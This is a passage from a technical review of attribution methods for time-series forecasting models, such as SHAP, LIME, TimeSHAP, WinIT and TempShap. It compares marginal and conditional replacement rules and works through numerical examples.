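$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) = 0.8, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.8) = 0,$$

and conditional replacement gives

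$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.64) = 0.48, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.64 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.8) = 0.32.$$

Under the second rule, lag 2 receives 40% of the credit for a forecast that doesn't use it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the general formula for a linear model with two standardized inputs. If the second input has a weight of zero, its score is still $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_1 x_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\beta_1$ is the weight on the first input. Here the score is 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.32. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works out the extreme case, in which two yes-or-no inputs always have the same value. The model copies the first input, but the second still gets half the credit.

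The credit also depends on how many lags the analyst includes that the model doesn't use. If the analyst adds lag 3 and it also equals 1, the conditional scores for lags 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.39, 0.23 and 0.17. Lag 1's share of the credit falls from 60% to 49%, although the model and the forecast are unchanged.

None of this violates Shapley's rules, which guarantee a score of zero to an input that never changes $v$. Under conditional replacement, lag 2 changes $v$ from 0 to 0.64. Its score of 0.32 measures how informative lag 2 is about the forecast, not how much the model relies on it. Someone who learned only that lag 2 was 1 would raise her expectation of the model's forecast from 0 to 0.64. The score is half that rise because lag 2 adds nothing once she knows lag 1.

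### The case for conditional replacement

Aas and colleagues use Lundberg and Lee's own definition of $v(S)$ as a conditional average. They add that this average predicts the model's forecast with the smallest expected squared error when only the lags in $S$ are known. They therefore treat marginal replacement as an inaccurate shortcut and measure how inaccurate it is. In simulations with a linear model and three equally correlated inputs, Kernel SHAP did worse than every conditional method once the correlation passed 0.05. With ten inputs from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, Kernel SHAP's scores were off by 1.18 on average, compared with 0.20 for the best conditional method.

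These figures don't establish which rule is right, because Aas and colleagues treated conditional Shapley values as the true scores. One of their ten inputs had no influence on the outcome, yet its "true" score would generally not be zero when the inputs were correlated. The simulations do show that marginal replacement is a poor approximation for anyone who already wants conditional scores.

Another argument against marginal replacement is that it runs the model on impossible windows, combinations of inputs that were not in its training data, where its output has little practical relevance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, credit this argument to a 2019 paper by Frye and colleagues. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) repeat it in *shapr*, a description of software for conditional Shapley values.

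Suppose the noise in the example series is normal and lag 1 is two standard deviations above average. In the real process, lag 2 would then be more than two standard deviations below average about once in a billion cases, but marginal replacement produces a lag 2 that low about once in 44 draws.

### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by treating the model as a small causal system. Their argument has these premises:

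1. An attribution should describe what the model's output depends on.
2. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output, whatever causes what in the world outside.
3. To learn what a cause does, we should set it to a value ourselves. Looking at cases where it happened to have that value mixes in the effects of everything that goes along with it.
4. When we set one input by hand, the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution.

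The average output after such an intervention is exactly $v_{\text{marg}}(S)$. They therefore regard the definition in Lundberg and Lee's paper as wrong and the shortcut in the accompanying software as right, and advise against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

If the question is which inputs the model relies on, this argument is hard to dispute for the one-lag forecaster, because we could set lag 2 to any number and the forecast would stay at 0.8. But a model may not behave sensibly on the windows that the intervention creates. A linear model applies the same formula to every window, so unrealistic ones do no harm. For other models, the scores can depend on how the model behaves on windows that would never occur in real data.

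Rozenfeld, who favours marginal replacement, gives an example of this in a second paper, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024). In forecasting terms, suppose one input is lag 1, measured in standard deviations from its average, and the other is a flag that equals 1 when lag 1 is above average and 0 otherwise. The forecast equals lag 1 when lag 1 is below average and twice lag 1 when it is above. One model computes this as lag 1 plus lag 1 times the flag. Another is a decision tree that tests the flag first and then follows lag 1 closely, but its forecast stays constant where there are no data. Both models make the same forecast for every window that can occur.

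If lag 1 is 2, both models forecast 4. According to Rozenfeld's formulas, the flag's marginal score is about 0.3 for the equation and 1.2 for the tree. A third tree that never tests the flag would make the same forecasts, and its score for the flag would be zero. All three scores are correct by the marginal definition. They reflect real differences between the models, but only in what each forecasts when lag 1 is positive and the flag is 0, or the reverse.

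Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, and thinks the flaw in conditional replacement is more basic. His first paper shows that, with two inputs, conditional scores average the results of two opposite causal assumptions. In the one-lag example, if lag 2 influences lag 1, lag 2 gets 0.64 and lag 1 gets 0.16. If lag 1 influences lag 2, lag 1 gets all 0.8. The averages are 0.32 for lag 2 and 0.48 for lag 1, as before. In a time series the second assumption is impossible, because lag 1 happened later. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) instead let the analyst state which inputs influence which.

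Defenders of conditional replacement can answer that they never claimed either lag influences the other. If they use 0.32 to mean only that lag 2 is informative, they have made no causal claim to refute. This answer works as long as they keep to that meaning, but people usually read a chart titled "feature importance" as a list of what drove the forecast.

Conditional scores also have a practical weakness, because they require estimates of the distributions. One method in Jullum and colleagues' software fits a separate model for every coalition, or 4,094 models for twelve lags. The software offers ten approaches, and the scores depend partly on which one is used.

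### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement should depend on the purpose. They describe marginal replacement as "true to the model" and conditional replacement as "true to the data", and support their argument with one example of each.

The first concerns loan applicants who want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform to predict default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by their scores and then set up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores than with scores from the other rule. This was almost bound to happen, because setting an input to its average in a linear model removes exactly its marginal score. Still, the example shows that the other rule could lead an applicant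 to spend effort changing something that the bank's model doesn't use.

In the second example, a biologist wants to find genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that was the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores spread credit from the genes the lasso kept to correlated genes it dropped. They found that an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs, spreads the credit by itself, so an analyst can change the model instead of the replacement rule.

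Calling conditional scores "true to the data" can be misleading with time series. In the one-lag example, the marginal scores of 0.8 and 0 match the equation that generated the series, but the conditional scores don't. Conditional scores reflect correlations in the data, as Chen and colleagues say at one point. This helps when a model may have picked the wrong member of a correlated group, but it takes credit away from the right lag when the model has picked it.

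Chen and colleagues' mortality data show the same dilution as the third lag above. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received conditional credit and the other inputs lost some. They point out that if a lender has left a sensitive attribute out of its model, conditional scores may reveal that other inputs stand in for it. A plain table of correlations can also do this.

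### Attempts at a compromise

Rozenfeld's second paper keeps marginal replacement but restricts the reference data. In a model of French motor insurance claims, he compared each driver only with drivers of the same age. This avoids combinations such as a very young driver with a no-claims record that takes years to build. The scores for that record changed considerably, while those for most other inputs hardly changed. But age no longer gets a score, because everyone in the comparison has the same age. To give age a score again, Rozenfeld had to assume that age influences the record and not the reverse. A forecaster who compares a July window only with other July windows similarly loses the score for the season.

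One of the methods from Cardenas and colleagues replaces a single lag with a prediction from the other lags and measures how far the model's output moves. In the one-lag example, lag 1 becomes 0.8 and the output drops from 0.8 to 0.64. Lag 2 correctly gets zero, since replacing it changes nothing, and the window stays plausible. But lag 1 gets only 0.16, because lag 2 predicts most of its value. The score reflects only the part of lag 1 that the other lags can't predict, so it is much smaller than the model's reliance on lag 1.

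Another option is a forecaster that doesn't need replacement values for missing inputs. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, by Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, describes a neural network that can forecast from any subset of its inputs. $v(S)$ is then the network's actual forecast from the inputs in $S$, but the scores still don't return to the marginal ones. A network that had learned to forecast the example series well from lag 2 alone would forecast 0.64, and the scores would again be 0.48 and 0.32. This time lag 2's share would be justified, because the network does use lag 2 when lag 1 is missing.

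The choice between marginal and conditional replacement can change how much a model appears to rely on earlier inputs. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) computed both kinds of score for a network that predicts survival from patients' past visits. Marginal scores put nearly all the weight on the latest time step, while conditional scores gave more to earlier history. On simulated data, conditional replacement halved the typical error of the scores for one network and doubled it for another.

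### The same trouble in LIME

LIME's perturbations raise the same issue, even though LIME doesn't use coalitions. Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution, along with SHAP's definition of $v$, among the hidden choices that determine an attribution. LIME's default software draws each lag separately across its whole range, so it can put a January value between two July values, just as marginal replacement does. Adding a little noise to the real window instead keeps the perturbed windows more plausible. But a boosted-tree model's output is constant between its thresholds, so LIME may find slopes of zero if the noise is very small.

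An analyst might instead draw perturbed windows that respect the autocorrelation. She then meets an old problem in regression. LIME has to separate the slope for lag 1 from the slope for lag 2, and it can do so only from windows in which the two differ. If two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each fitted slope is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

When LIME perturbs neighbouring lags together, the variance of its slopes is 2.8 times as large at a correlation of 0.8 as with uncorrelated perturbations, and about 25 times as large at 0.98. This doesn't affect an exactly linear forecaster, because the fitted line leaves no error to amplify. With a curved or stepped forecaster, a new sample of perturbed windows can move much of the slope from one lag to its neighbour. For these forecasters, keeping the perturbed windows plausible makes LIME's slopes less stable.

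Retraining the forecaster also makes LIME and SHAP attributions less stable. If lags 1 and 2 are nearly always equal, a model that multiplies lag 1 by 0.8 and a model that multiplies each lag by 0.4 make nearly the same forecasts. LIME with independent noise gives slopes of 0.8 and 0 for the first model and 0.4 and 0.4 for the second, and both results are accurate.

Correlation also strongly affects explanations outside forecasting. In *Stabilising Explainability Fragility in Cybersecurity AI*, Vourganas and Michala prove that correlated inputs increase the variance of attributions, and study the effect in network intrusion detection systems. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on data with known right answers. They found that correlation affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did, and that LIME's explanations worsened most as the number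 of inputs grew.

### Scoring lags in groups

If the data can't separate two neighbouring lags, an obvious response is to stop scoring them separately. Pizarroso Gonzalo (2026) tested this in a benchmark of forecasting models. He generated series with known drivers and trained three kinds of model on their lags: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and two neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer similar to Informer. He then refitted the models with small changes and compared the rankings of the inputs.

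SHAP's rankings of single lags were unstable between refits. Its rankings of groups of lags were more stable, and for the tree models grouping raised the rank correlation between refits by as much as 0.23. Part of such a gain arises because a handful of groups can change places in fewer ways than dozens of lags. The removal tests are stronger evidence. Dropping a few of the top-ranked single lags barely reduced the models' accuracy, while dropping the whole group that belonged to a true driver reduced it a lot. The top-ranked lags were therefore largely redundant, and a high score for one didn't mean the forecast needed it.

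Pizarroso Gonzalo also used a different shuffling method, blocked permutation. Shukla's check on the airline model was an ordinary permutation test, which treats rows as interchangeable. Neighbouring rows of a time series are nearly identical, so that test overstates the amount of independent evidence. Blocked permutation moves whole stretches of consecutive rows and keeps the order within each stretch. It produced more cautious estimates of reliance, and in seasonal data it could change which driver ranked first. Blocking alone does not make the windows plausible, because a shuffled lag 1 still sits next to a lag 2 from another time. Moving all the lags of a series together solves that problem.

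There are two ways to score a group of lags. Aas and colleagues score each input, cluster the inputs by rank correlation, and add up the scores in each cluster. The other way is to treat each group as a single player in Shapley's formula, so its lags join a coalition together. Twelve lags in four groups then form 16 coalitions instead of 4,096, and the lags within a group always come from the same real window.

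In the one-lag example, grouping lags 1 and 2 makes the choice of replacement rule irrelevant, because the group contains every input and scores 0.8 under either rule. But if lags 1 to 3 form one group and lags 4 to 6 another, the analyst must still decide what replaces the first group while the second stays. Aas and colleagues ran into this problem with a model of mortgage default, in which they sorted 28 inputs into twelve groups, all calculated from customers' account histories. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other under conditional replacement and lowered it more than any other under marginal replacement.

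Jullum and colleagues' software combines all the lags of a variable by default when it explains a forecast. In one example, a two-lag model forecasts the next day's temperature as about 10.7 degrees below an average of 15.3. When the lags are scored separately by conditional replacement, lag 1 accounts for −5.98 and lag 2 for −4.67. A reader can't tell how much of the −4.67 comes from the model's weight on lag 2 and how much comes from lag 2's correlation with lag 1. The combined score of −10.65 avoids that ambiguity, but a reader learns from it only that recent days were cold.

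How much information is lost by scoring lags as a group depends on the model. When both lags are 10 above average, Yule's sunspot forecaster gets +16.8 from lag 1 and −10 from lag 2, which a group score combines into +6.8. A forecaster that multiplied lag 1 by 0.68 and ignored lag 2 would get the same group score. But if both forecasters were run forward on their own forecasts, this one would return steadily to the average, while Yule's would go through an eleven-year cycle.

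## Attribution methods designed for time series

Since 2020, researchers have developed attribution methods for models that take sequences as input. These methods differ in what they remove from the input window, what they put in its place and what they report. Researchers designed most of them for classifiers, such as a model that predicts whether a payment is fraudulent, but analysts can also apply them to forecasts.

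### Groups of events, windows and sensors

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes on a summary of the earlier steps, called its hidden state. Running Kernel SHAP on the latest step alone leaves that summary unchanged, so it attributes the whole output to that step. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the input as a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each event. It replaces whole columns, whole rows or single cells with training averages and reports their Shapley values for the model's output.

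A sequence of a hundred events has too many coalitions to run, so Bento and colleagues merge old events that seem not to matter. Their algorithm splits the sequence into a recent part and an old part and calculates exact Shapley values for the two, which takes only four model runs. It starts with just the latest event in the recent part and moves the split back one event at a time until the old part's score falls below a threshold. All the events in the old part then share one score.

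They tested this on a model that detects bank account takeovers and gives an output between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.025 cut the median sequence from 138.5 events to 14, and the scores varied less between repeated runs. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the output. In one sequence it contributed almost nothing, while an event four steps earlier contributed 0.48. That event was a change of account settings, followed by a login and several transfers, a pattern fraud analysts recognize as a typical takeover. High scores for the client's age also suggested possible bias, and an audit then found more false alarms for older clients.

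The merging step can go wrong in seasonal data. A simple forecaster for the airline series adds lags 1 and 12 and subtracts lag 13, which applies last year's change from July to August to this year. For August 1960 it forecasts 622 + 559 − 548 = 633. Measured from the series average of 280, the SHAP scores are +342 for lag 1, +279 for lag 12 and −268 for lag 13. TimeSHAP's first split separates lag 1 from lags 2 to 13. Because lags 12 and 13 nearly cancel, the older group scores only +11, less than 2% of the forecast. With a threshold of 2.5%, the algorithm would merge all twelve older lags, and the forecast would appear to depend almost entirely on lag 1.

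Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, criticize TimeSHAP for assuming that the oldest events matter least. This is slightly unfair, since TimeSHAP does check the older events' total contribution, though not the individual contributions that make it up. WindowSHAP removes windows of consecutive time steps anywhere in the sequence. Nayebi and colleagues define the missing values by a conditional average, as Lundberg and Lee do. The method calculates a Shapley value for each window and divides it equally among its time steps. One version uses windows of a fixed length, another slides a single window along the sequence, and a third starts with one long window and keeps halving any window whose score exceeds a threshold. On hospital records with 120 hourly steps, merging ten neighbouring hours cut the computing time by 80%.

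García-García and colleagues suggest using WindowSHAP on a model that predicts when a government will default, to see whether it reacts to a year of gradual decline or to a shock in the last week. Window scores suit that question, but the answer depends on where the windows begin and end. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a series into segments.

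Opposite scores of neighbouring steps can cancel within a window. Nayebi and colleagues consider this an advantage because they take a total near zero to mean that the window doesn't matter. This is wrong for the airline forecaster, where lags 12 and 13 would form a window with a score of +11. The halving version might never split that window, in which case the analyst would miss the two inputs that carry the seasonal information.

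*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) groups the readings of industrial equipment by moment, by device or by stage of the production process. It replaces a whole group with values from sampled training windows and reports one Shapley value per group. The paper defines the method with conditional replacement, but the program inserts the samples without regard to the known values, which is marginal replacement.

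Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested ShaTS on data from a small water treatment plant that suffered staged cyberattacks. Their neural network read ten seconds of data at a time and detected 21 of the 28 attacks. In 14 of those 21, the device with the highest ShaTS score was one that the attackers had targeted. When they calculated a SHAP score for every reading and added up the scores for each device, the top-scoring device was a targeted one in only 6. Part of that gap may be sampling error, because the second method had to estimate 690 scores from 3,428 coalitions.

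The test checks whether ShaTS identifies the attacked device, which may not be the device the network relied on. In one case the attackers targeted a valve labelled MV303, and ShaTS gave the highest score to another valve, MV301. This counts as a mistake, but the score may be correct if the network detected the attack from its effect on MV301.

### Replacements from a learned generator

Training averages and randomly drawn samples produce windows that the real process never would. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, avoid this by training a second model, a generator, to produce plausible values for the missing readings. Their method, FIT, works with the model's predicted distribution, such as the probabilities that a patient will live or die. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,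 and scores a reading $S$ taken at time $t$ as

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t \,\|\, P_t^{S}\big).$$

$P_t$ is the prediction from everything known at time $t$, and $P_{t-1}$ is the prediction from one step earlier. To score a reading $S$, FIT also computes $P_t^S$, the prediction when $S$ is the only new reading kept and the generator fills in the others from the same moment. If a patient's predicted risk jumps at noon and the noon heart rate alone reproduces the jump, the second term is zero and the heart rate gets the full score.

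With a single series, there are no other series to remove, so the second term is always zero and FIT measures only how much the newest value changed the prediction. It doesn't score the effect of lag 12 on today's forecast.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address delayed effects with a method called WinIT. It removes a whole run of recent values, has a generator fill them in from the values before the run, and records how far the prediction moves. The score of lag $k$ is the difference between two such runs:

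$$\text{score of lag } k = \text{effect of removing lags } 1 \text{ to } k \;-\; \text{effect of removing lags } 1 \text{ to } k-1.$$

In a test on simulated data where a spike changes the correct label after a delay, WinIT scored 0.996 and FIT scored 0.002 on the area under the precision–recall curve. This measure is 1 when every important reading ranks above all the others.

WinIT can still credit a lag that the model doesn't use. The earlier forecaster, which multiplies lag 1 by 0.8, gives an example when both lags equal 1, the series averages zero, and the effect is measured as the change in the forecast. If lag 1 is missing, the generator fills in 0.8 on average, and the forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.64, a change of 0.16. If both lags are missing, the generator fills in zero on average for lag 1, and the forecast falls by the full 0.8. Lag 1 therefore gets 0.16 and lag 2 gets 0.8 − 0.16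 = 0.64. These scores match the Shapley scores that assume older values influence newer ones. They describe how information about the forecast arrived over time, which is reasonable to want to know, but they give four-fifths of the credit to a lag that has no effect on the calculation.

### Learned masks

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, searches for a small set of readings that the model's prediction depends on. It builds a mask that gives every reading a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, and lower values move it closer to a smoothed version of the series, such as a moving average. An optimizer adjusts the whole mask to affect the prediction as intended, while a penalty keeps the number of selected readings small. The finished mask is the explanation.

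The smoothed values stay close to the surrounding data, so the altered windows are fairly realistic. But in a series that changes slowly, a value and its moving average are nearly the same. If lags 1, 2 and 3 all equal 1, smoothing lag 1 leaves it at 1, so the forecast doesn't change even if the model uses only that lag. Dynamask is therefore better at finding reliance on sudden changes than on the general level of a series. In Leung and colleagues' simulations, it always ranked the spike first when the label changed immediately, and usually did when the label changed after a delay. It also did best, narrowly ahead of WinIT, on data in which the important variable changes with a hidden state, although no method scored above 0.28 there.

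### Planted signals and deletion tests

A planted signal is a dependence that researchers build into simulated data so that they know the right attribution in advance. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built an early benchmark with planted signals in 70 simulated datasets. Each example had 50 variables over 50 time steps. They added a constant to a known block of these values for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained several kinds of neural network and applied ten attribution methods, including three based on Shapley values, to networks that classified more than 95% of the examples correctly.

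The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. Ismail and colleagues improved the results by scoring the time steps first, then scoring the variables within the important steps, and multiplying the two scores. The results depended more on the network being explained than on the attribution method.

They also ran deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much worse the model performs. A large drop is supposed to mean that the scores were right. But in most cases, the methods that caused the steepest drops had the lowest precision and recall against the planted signal. Tonekaboni and colleagues' results on their own spike data show a milder mismatch. Integrated Gradients caused the largest average drop in performance but scored 0.67 for finding the spike. A simpler method, which replaced each reading with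 one drawn from the data, scored 0.93.

Deletion tests have the same problem as the methods they evaluate, because they must also replace the removed values with something. Tonekaboni and colleagues carried the previous value forward to the end of the sequence. Leung and colleagues point out that this erases more data when the removed reading comes early, which favours methods that pick early readings. They tried two alternatives that stop replacing values once the series has moved far enough from its starting value, and found that the choice could change which method appeared best. Nayebi and colleagues replaced each important value with the series maximum minus that value, which turns peaks into troughs. WindowSHAP did well on this test, but a model may perform badly on an altered window simply because the window is unusual.

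Later benchmarks have mostly refined the planted-signal approach. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides a software package that adds a short pattern to a background signal and records its position, so researchers no longer have to build these tests from scratch. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compares deletion-type tests with known positions to investigate why evaluations differ between classes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the right answer as the change in the model's output when researchers change part of the input.

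That last definition has an advantage, because a planted position describes the data, and a trained model may use only part of the signal. It is also harder to apply, since someone has to choose the replacement values for the part being changed. None of these designs fully reproduces the difficulty of forecasting. When a pattern is added to a background, the researcher sets where it ends, but in an autocorrelated series, lags 11 and 13 also contain information about lag 12.

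### TempShap

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, developed their method for forecasters. TempShap removes single cells of the input grid, each holding one variable at one lag, and replaces them with training averages. Where SHAP divides up the forecast, TempShap divides up the forecast's accuracy:

$$v(S) = -\,(y - \hat y_S)^2,$$

where $y$ is the value that actually occurred and $\hat y_S$ is the forecast when only the cells in $S$ are known. A positive score means that the cell made the forecast more accurate. The output is a large table with a separate score for every window, variable, lag, target and forecast step. An analyst can use it to see when in the window a variable matters and how its effect changes along the forecast horizon.

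To estimate the scores, the program starts with every cell at its average and restores the cells one by one in a random order, then repeats this in the reverse order. Zhao and colleagues prove that for a linear forecaster, one such pair of orders gives the exact Shapley values. For other models, the program averages over many pairs.

In the main comparison, the window had 24 positions, numbered from 0 for the oldest. The target depended on one variable around position 9 (lag 15) and on another around position 17 (lag 7). Each variable's scores were summarized by their centroid, the average position weighted by score size. The centroids were 9.4 and 16.4 for TempShap. They were 9.4 and 15.2 for PAX-TS, which perturbs small parts of the window without forming coalitions and used the same number of model runs. Methods that score whole variables or long stretches could not locate both signals.

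TempShap's two small errors are both shifts towards the middle of the window, as would happen if cells without any signal also received small scores. More importantly, the simulated values were independent from one time step to the next. Each signal was present only at its planted position, so the test had a clear right answer but lacked the autocorrelation that makes real lags hard to separate.

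On real weather, transformer temperature and exchange rate data, most profiles were nearly flat, and the centroids fell between 11.4 and 14.3. A model has a centroid of 11.5 whether it relies equally on all 24 positions or only on the oldest and newest. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a single centroid can't show such differences.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested how the methods handle inputs that can substitute for each other. Two variables were noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.98. They measured how much worse the forecast became without both copies, then calculated what share of that effect each method assigned to the pair. TempShap assigned 104%, while removing one copy at a time and adding the two effects gave 50%.

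A small example shows how Shapley values include the half of the joint value that removing one copy at a time misses. Suppose the forecast is the average of two copies, both equal to 1, the true value is 1 and the baseline is 0. The squared error is 0 with both copies, 0.25 with one and 1 with neither. Removing either copy alone raises the error by 0.25, so the two losses add up to 0.5, half of the joint value of 1. The Shapley calculation also counts the 0.75 reduction in error when the first copy becomes known. It gives each copy the average of 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.5, so the two values add up to the full joint value.

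The shortfall in this example comes from squaring the error. Measured by the forecast itself, each removal lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and the two effects add up to the whole. More generally, take a linear forecaster that gives two equally variable inputs the same weight and whose errors are unrelated to them. Removing one input at a time then recovers, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

of the joint value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs. This comes to 51% at a correlation of 0.98 and 83% at 0.20, close to the 50% and 84% that Zhao and colleagues measured with a neural network. At 0.80 the formula gives 56%, and they measured 42%.

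The 104% also depends on scoring single cells. When Zhao and colleagues scored whole variables instead, the same pair received about 347% of its joint value, split unevenly. They suggest that removing a variable's entire history gave the model very unrealistic inputs. Shapley's formula fixes only the total over all inputs, so a pair's share can change with the choice of units.

Zhao and colleagues also ran deletion tests on three real datasets, with three kinds of model and three training runs each. When they replaced deleted cells with averages, TempShap's ranking beat removing one cell at a time in 26 of 27 runs and beat PAX-TS in 24. This test favored TempShap because TempShap uses the same replacement rule. When they used conditional replacement, TempShap beat one-at-a-time removal in only 11 runs and PAX-TS in only 3.

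TempShap's ranking also puts the cells that reduce error first and the cells that increase it last. Deleting in that order leaves the misleading inputs in place, and in some runs the forecast became worse than with no real inputs. This improves the ranking's test result, although it shows which deletion order worsens the forecast fastest rather than which lags the model relies on most. A ranking that ignored the sign lost most of the advantage in the first test but had the best median result in the second.

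Zhao and colleagues say that TempShap explains error after the fact. For the July 1960 airline forecast, an analyst would have to wait for the true figure of 622 before calculating any scores. The sign of a score also means something different than in SHAP. A lag that raises the forecast gets a positive score if the forecast would otherwise have been too low, and can get a negative one if it was already too high. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that divides up the forecast instead of the error, and the centroids moved by at most 0.3 positions.

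### Three small forecasters and a dependence graph

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) asks for a different kind of explanation. It argues that an explanation should recover a graph with an arrow from each input to each forecast that directly depends on it. By its definition, an input has an arrow if it still carries information about the forecast once all the other inputs (and the model's other forecasts) are known. An explanation that implies the same dependences as this graph is "DAG-faithful", after the term directed acyclic graph. The paper derives two conditions for attributions:

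1. *On-manifold evaluation.* Two models that agree on every window the process can produce must get the same scores.
2. *Conditional separation.* An input that carries no information about the forecast beyond the other inputs must get a score of zero.

The paper tests existing methods on three forecasters that take two lags. Model 1 is $\beta \cdot \text{lag 1}$, and model 2 is $\beta \cdot \text{lag 1} + \gamma \cdot \text{lag 2}$. In the data for both, lag 1 equals $\delta$ times lag 2 plus noise. Model 3 is

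$$\beta \cdot \text{lag 1} + \gamma\,(\text{lag 1} - \delta \cdot \text{lag 2}),$$

and its data have no noise, so the bracket is always zero and the model makes the same forecasts as model 1. According to the paper, lag 2 should get a score of zero in models 1 and 3 and a positive score in model 2.

| Method | Lag 2 in model 1 | Lag 2 in model 2 | Lag 2 in model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
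| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

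ShapTime is another adaptation of SHAP to sequences, and TS-MULE is the version of LIME that replaces whole segments. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the window, and Temporal Integrated Gradients adapts Integrated Gradients to sequences.

The paper describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising methods because they never gave lag 2 undeserved credit. The table supports this only weakly, since a program that always printed zero would get the same results as FIT and WinIT. FIT scores a reading only against the prediction made at the same moment, so its formula can't measure how lag 2 affects the current forecast. The paper also describes FIT as removing the reading it scores, but FIT keeps that reading and removes the others. WinIT's zero in model 1 is surprising, because the calculation above for a forecaster of the same form gives the unread lag a large score.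 Dynamask gets all three answers right only if 0.01 counts as positive. With a slightly higher threshold, it would fail on model 2 and TS-MULE would pass on model 1.

According to the paper's main theorem, SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general. According to the proof sketch, which uses a forecaster like model 1, lag 2 gets a nonzero Shapley value under both marginal and conditional replacement because autocorrelation lets it shift the expected forecast. This argument holds only for conditional SHAP, which gave the unread lag a score of 0.32 in the earlier example. Under marginal replacement, the same lag scored zero because knowing lag 2 does not affect what replaces lag 1. The paper's table also shows 0.00 for Kernel SHAP in model 1.

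The paper's vocabulary may have contributed to the mistake. It uses "marginal conditioning" to mean conditioning on one input while ignoring the rest, which is a form of conditional replacement. Its appendix correctly shows that a score of this kind can fail to separate models 1 and 2. If $\beta$ is 1, $\gamma$ is −1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, a one-unit rise in lag 2 goes with a rise of 0.5 in model 1's expected forecast and a fall of 0.5 in model 2's, so a score that ignores the sign is the same for both models. The appendix then extends this result to SHAP and LIME, although Kernel SHAP separates the two models in the table by 0.00 to 0.42.

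Model 3 is a better counterexample for marginal SHAP, but it is also flawed because each lag in its data exactly determines the other. Neither lag adds information once the other is known, so by the paper's definition neither has an arrow to the forecast. The graph would then show a forecast that depends on nothing, although the paper draws an arrow from lag 1.

If a tiny amount of noise were added to lag 1, the bracket in model 3 would no longer always be zero, lag 2 would carry information that lag 1 doesn't, and lag 2 would get an arrow under the definition. Kernel SHAP's score of 0.20 for lag 2 would then be correct, even though the forecasts would barely change. The dispute over model 3 is the older one between marginal and conditional replacement. Even without the noise, model 3 reads lag 2, so changing lag 2 by hand would change its output. The first condition rules out this evidence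 because the altered window could never occur.

The paper proposes replacing lists of scores with a "transition tensor", a table with an entry for each combination of input variable, forecast variable, lag and, if there are several, forecast step. Averaging the entries over many windows and keeping those above a threshold would give the graph. The paper doesn't supply a formula for the entries that meets both conditions, and identifies this as the central open problem. TempShap's table already has all of these dimensions, but its entries are scores based on training averages, which violate the first condition. For a one-step forecast of a single series, the tensor has just one entry per lag, the same shape as an ordinary list of attributions.

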